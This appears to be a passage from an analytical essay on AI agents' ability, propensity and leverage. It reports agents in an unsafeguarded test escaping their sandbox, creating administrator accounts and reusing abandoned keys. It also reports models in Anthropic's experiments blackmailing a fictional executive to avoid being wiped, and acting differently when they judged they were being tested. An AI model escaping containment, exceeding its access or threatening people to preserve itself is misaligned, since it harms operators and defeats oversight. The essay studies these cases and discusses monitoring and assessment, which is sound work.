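### Tests with the safeguards switched off

OpenAI and AISI both removed safeguards to find out the most that the models could do. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI also hadn't explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do online. Removing safeguards is a sensible way to look for abilities, because a safeguard that stops an agent early also keeps testers from seeing what it would have managed next. But we can't infer from the results what a customer's copy of the same model can do. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, but OpenAI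 tested it without the public version's filters.

Some safeguards limit what the deployed system can do. A filter that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model leaves the model's skill intact but stops users from drawing on it for those requests. In Morriss's terms, the model keeps the ability while the system as a whole lacks the ableness. METR did not test OpenAI's filters but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

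Other safeguards mainly affect propensity. The model customers use comes with standing instructions to stay within bounds, which it could in principle ignore. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with its production instructions and software.

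That is a large reduction, though the figure comes from the company that sells the model. It also shows that applying the rate from a test without safeguards directly to the public version would be misleading. But a low rate doesn't make an action impossible. If AISI's rate of 10 in 122 fell a hundredfold, agents would still take unsanctioned action in about one run in 1,200. The rate in ordinary use may be lower still, since few customers give an agent an impossible hacking task.

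### Responding to what agents did and to what they could do

OpenAI had tried to fix the problem once, shortly before the intrusion. On June 26, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the software server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents overloaded the server, which failed on July 4. OpenAI then rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used and resumed testing on July 7. By the early hours of July 8, agents had found another way to reach the internet.

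The repair addressed what the agents had done, but not their ability to find another route. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Those signs were records of past conduct, but they were useful mainly as evidence of what the agents might do next.

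After the intrusion, OpenAI again began by cleaning up what the agents had done. It removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, disabled the parts of the server they had used for messages, and stopped ExploitGym. It also expanded training to make the models less likely to behave unsafely, and extended the automatic monitoring of their reasoning and actions so that staff can stop a run while it is under way. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

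Other measures would have made sense even if every agent had behaved well. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet even indirectly, and runs untrusted code in isolated virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls. It designed the new system on the assumption that a model may find a weakness nobody knows about and take over part of the system. OpenAI is also using its own models to search for weaknesses before an agent exploits them.

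OpenAI also shut down the whole family of research models behind most of the intrusion. Staff reported on July 23 that they had stopped all the workloads using these models, but they later found one more version and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI would have shut down an agent that used one of these models even if the agent had done nothing wrong and had a responsibility score of 0. That was reasonable, because about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single model. What one copy did is good evidence of what another could do with the same access and enough time, even if the second copy has done nothing wrong.

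### Is propensity what matters for risk?

One might object that people who worry about AI agents should care about propensity rather than ability. An agent that could break into a company but almost never tries may be less dangerous than a less capable one that tries every day. Restricting access also has a drawback, since OpenAI's agents needed the software server for legitimate work. Investigators care about propensity too. According to The Decoder, one question METR wants answered after such incidents is whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances.

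The objection is right that ability alone isn't enough to predict how much harm to expect, but propensity can change while access stays the same. OpenAI examined one of the training runs behind the main research model and found that the model probed its environment in forbidden ways increasingly often as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing. An estimate made early in that run would have been too low by the end, even if the model's access had never changed. AISI had experience testing such models, yet Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour in AISI's July runs was more severe than the institute had anticipated.

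Another model may also gain the same access. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI research model found keys that earlier agents had left on the software server and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI could not have learned how the second model would behave by measuring the first model's propensity, however accurately.

Limits on access can fail too. The repair in early July failed within about two days. But if OpenAI had found and revoked the abandoned keys, no later model could have used them, whatever its propensity to do so.

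## An AI system holding information it could use against its operator

The keys that OpenAI's agents left on the software server had no effect until another agent used them. A damaging secret can have an effect before anyone uses it, because a person who fears exposure may give in without being threatened. *Latent leverage* is a capacity to harm someone, or to withhold a benefit from them, that exists before any threat or demand. An AI system that reads a company's email could easily acquire it. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of experiments in which models learned such a secret and often used it.

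### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each worked as an agent inside a fictional company and could read the company's email. In the scenario VentureBeat describes, the emails showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair and that the company would wipe the system at 5 p.m. that day. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote to Johnson that his wife, the board and others would receive details of the affair unless he cancelled the wipe.

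| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% (adapted test) |
| o3 | 9% (adapted test) |
| o4-mini | 1% (adapted test) |

The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last three models come from iAfrica, which explains that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had misread the original prompts. The low rates come from adapted versions of the main test, so they are not strictly comparable with the high ones.

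Anthropic's researchers say they deliberately left the models with a choice between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace would usually offer other options. They had seen no such behaviour in real use. They also left out safeguards such as human review of the agent's messages. Telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage only reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. Some models blackmailed Johnson even when the system replacing them would have had the same goals.

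In another test, the researchers asked Claude to judge whether its situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it thought it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap is a good reason to be careful with a low blackmail rate from a scenario that a model might recognise as a test.

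Several newer models have not blackmailed anyone in tests of this scenario. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has done so. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and found no harmful action in 48 runs, only 24 of which involved blackmail. A model that blackmailed 6.5% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of not doing so in 24 runs. The paper suggests that developers may have trained their models on the published scenario. Neither result covers newer models from Google or DeepSeek.

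Anthropic's work gives that suspicion some support. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on made-up temptations, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations far from its training. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of a model resisting temptations much like those in the tests, its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's ethical reasoning to the examples reduced the rate to 3%. Anthropic admits that its audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

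All of these figures measure models' propensity to blackmail, not their ability to do it. A new model that does not blackmail Johnson has still read the same emails as Claude Opus 4 and can still send messages. If training has made it incapable of trying, one could doubt that it is able to blackmail him, just as one could doubt that a person who cannot bring herself to touch a spider is able to pick one up. But the company would be unwise to rely on this, because the next model it installs will have access to the same mailbox.

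### Three versions of the scenario

A small causal model, adapted from the one for the president's veto, helps to separate holding a secret from using it.

- I is 1 if the system holds information that would damage the executive.
- K is 1 if the executive knows what the system holds.
- R is 1 if he orders the replacement. He doesn't if I and K are both 1, because he foresees a threat that he could not resist.
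- T is 1 if the system threatens him after he orders the replacement.
- S is 1 if the system stays. This happens if he never orders the replacement, or if he does and then receives a threat backed by real information.

In the first version, the executive doesn't know about the information the system holds. He orders the replacement, the system threatens him, and he gives in. In the second, he knows about the information, foresees the threat and keeps the system. In the third, he again doesn't know about the information and orders the replacement, and the system does nothing.

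| Version | Executive knows | Threat | Result | Responsibility score for a threat | Responsibility score for holding the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | No | Yes | System stays | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Foreseen threat | Yes | No | System stays | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Unused secret | No | No | Company replaces system | 0 | 0 |

Only the first version resembles what Anthropic observed. Even there, the executive giving in is an assumption, because Johnson is fictional and the tests only counted threats. The second and third versions are hypothetical.

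The scores are Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility for the result in each row. A score based on what the system did is positive only in the first version, although the system holds the same information in all three. Adding the information to the model as a variable makes the score positive in the second version too, because the executive would have gone ahead if the system had known nothing. The score stays at zero in the third version, because the replacement happens whether or not the system holds the information.

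A defender of causal scores could count the system's silence in the third version as a cause of the replacement. But, as with the silent officer, someone would first have to find out whether the system could have made an effective threat.

The second version also doesn't require the system to be willing to blackmail anyone. Suppose the executive thinks exposure would be 20 times as bad for him as keeping an outdated system. He will then keep it if he puts the chance of exposure above 1 in 20. An executive who has read about the 96% rate might keep a newer model that would never have exposed him, partly because of how older models behaved.

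### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

A model can also stay in service without holding a secret or having any strategy. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, which had been the default model for most ChatGPT users. Many users were unhappy. The next day, as Willison recorded, chief executive Sam Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it when deciding how long to offer older models. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes the decision as a swift reversal.

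SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports a further announcement on August 12 that GPT-4o was now available by default to all paying ChatGPT users. According to VentureBeat, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

On January 29, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, ending a six-month reprieve. It said newer models now offered more of the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* points out that free users had lost access in August, so the figure probably understates demand among those who had the choice.

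Users again protested and threatened to cancel. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which relays reporting by Wired, mentions a petition with more than 20,000 signatures and letters to investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank. This time OpenAI did not give way. Software developers kept access through the API, the interface that lets other programs use the model, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

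In Brian Barry's terms, GPT-4o was lucky in the August reversal and unlucky in February. It did not exercise power in August, because it could not bring about its own return at will. None of these accounts suggests that it asked anyone to protest, and it could not have asked in ChatGPT once OpenAI had removed it from there. Even so, its conversational style was probably a but-for cause of its return, since users would hardly have protested as much over a model they found cold, so a responsibility score for the style could be as high as 1.

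The users have a better claim, because they demanded the model's return and got it. Probably none of them could have done this alone, as OpenAI would not have changed course over one cancelled subscription. Together they may have been able to delay the model's withdrawal, but the withdrawal in February suggests that they could not prevent it, or no longer could. By then most people had moved to newer models, so OpenAI had less to lose if the rest left.

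OpenAI's explanation is that some subscribers had needed more time to change how they worked and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. If so, the protest worked partly because the company learned something from it. The reports of cancellations make it likely that the threat to its income mattered too. OpenAI may have worried most about subscribers who had not yet complained or cancelled but were about to leave. Those subscribers would score 0 on a measure of participation in the protest.

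OpenAI could withdraw the model at any time during those six months. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), one supporter published a plan on October 7, 2026 that asks OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. He wants people with enough computing power to be able to run it themselves, so that OpenAI could no longer take it away.

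### Does unused leverage matter in itself?

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that depending on another's goodwill is bad for a person even if that goodwill lasts. In the Roman tradition he draws on, a slave with an indulgent master is still a slave. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) also describes an employee who can speak freely about the government only because her employer, who could fire her for it, is willing to let her.

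Pettit says that an agent *dominates* someone's choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving the person about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. By this definition, the system in the third version dominates the executive's decision about replacing it, even though it never threatens him and he doesn't know it could.

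That assumes an AI system can be an agent in the relevant sense. Pettit isn't writing about AI, but he counts any system as an agent if it can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of those circumstances. An email agent might well meet that definition.

The dominating agent must also know of its power, though its victim need not. A system that could search the mailbox but has never opened the emails about the affair has what Pettit calls a material power of interfering, which is not yet a power of interference. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects the *basic liberties*, the choices that people in a given society need in order to flourish, such as managing one's own affairs. Choosing a company's software or a particular chatbot probably isn't a basic liberty, so Pettit's view does not obviously give GPT-4o's users a serious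 complaint against OpenAI.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on domination lists as one of the main disputes whether one can dominate merely by having power, or only by exercising or abusing it. In Pettit's account of Niko Kolodny's 2023 book, Kolodny, who with Sean Ingham rejected the idea of power in numbers, objects that republicans like Pettit are "possibilists", who complain that in some counterfactual world another person treats you badly. He thinks this makes domination inescapable. Any number of people could band together and interfere with you, so by this standard countless groups would dominate everyone all the time.

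Pettit replies that interference may be possible *for* an agent that exists, or it may merely be possible *that* such an agent will come to exist. Strangers who have no idea that they could act together are not a group with power over you. By contrast, suppose you enter a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you if each knows that the others would back him up in telling you to leave. In both cases, you have reason to fear mistreatment in proportion to how likely it is. In the café, you can also complain that you are in other people's power, however unlikely they are to use it.

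Kolodny answers that not knowing about your own power is hardly an external constraint on using it, and that people will probably find out. Pettit accepts that they might, but says this only makes future domination likely. His distinction seems sound for strangers who have never met. It is less reassuring when applied to an AI system with an unread mailbox, since the system could learn what it needs with a single search.

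Kolodny's own complaint is about *subordination*, which means ranking below another person. It requires that the stronger party exercise its power or endorse the inequality, or that the weaker party submit, for example out of fear. If a human assistant held the secret, the first version could be subordination because the assistant exercises power, and the second because the executive submits. In the third, neither happens, so there would be no subordination unless the assistant endorsed the inequality. Pettit would find domination in all three. Kolodny's complaint doesn't apply to any version in which an AI system holds the secret, because he thinks that only natural persons can stand in this relation.

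None of this supports replacing talk of power with talk of causes. Pettit quotes Kolodny as accepting that my power over you includes what I *can* do to you, as well as what I do. They disagree about whether the executive has a complaint in the third version, not about whether the assistant has power over him. Pettit also considers the chance that someone will use a power. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, a reply to another critic, Thomas Simpson, he and Frank Lovett write that institutions should make freedom from domination as probable as possible. A company that sided with Kolodny would still want to know what its AI system could reveal, in order to judge how likely a threat was and how much harm it could do.

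### What an assessor would have to record

An assessor looking for latent leverage could begin by recording which files the system has opened and which others it could search, because an unread file can still give it leverage later. The assessor should also note whom the contents could hurt and whether the system can send messages without approval. Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the Anthropic study, recommends care with broad permissions, and the research team suggests giving a system only the information it needs. In the Johnson case, a system that handled invoices but could not open his personal messages would have had nothing to threaten him with.

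A system may also have leverage because people depend on it, even if it knows no secrets. The assessor would need to list what work would stop without the system and who would suffer. The fictional company seems to have depended on its system very little, since it was ready to wipe it that afternoon. Dependence would matter far more if a system ran a hospital's scheduling and nobody else knew how to do it.

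How hard a system is to replace is related to how much its operator depends on it, but the two can change separately. A hospital may depend entirely on its scheduling system and yet be able to install another one overnight. The best way to find out how hard replacement would be may be a drill in which staff run a substitute for a day. OpenAI learned part of the difficulty of withdrawing GPT-4o by doing it without warning in August 2025. When it tried again the following February, withdrawal was apparently easier, so an assessment made in August would have been out of date.

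The system's leverage depends on who knows the secret. The system can use a secret deliberately only if it knows it, and the executive can be deterred only if he knows or suspects that the system holds it. If his wife and the board already know about the affair, a threat to tell them is worthless. In one run that VentureBeat describes, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made no direct threat and instead emailed the executive's wife about his conduct, which harmed him but ended its leverage. The executive could have ended that leverage himself by telling her first.

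An assessor who recorded all of this in full would create a list of damaging secrets and the people they could hurt, and anyone who held the list would have leverage too. It would be safer to record only the kinds of information the system can reach, such as personal email or medical files, and leave out their contents.
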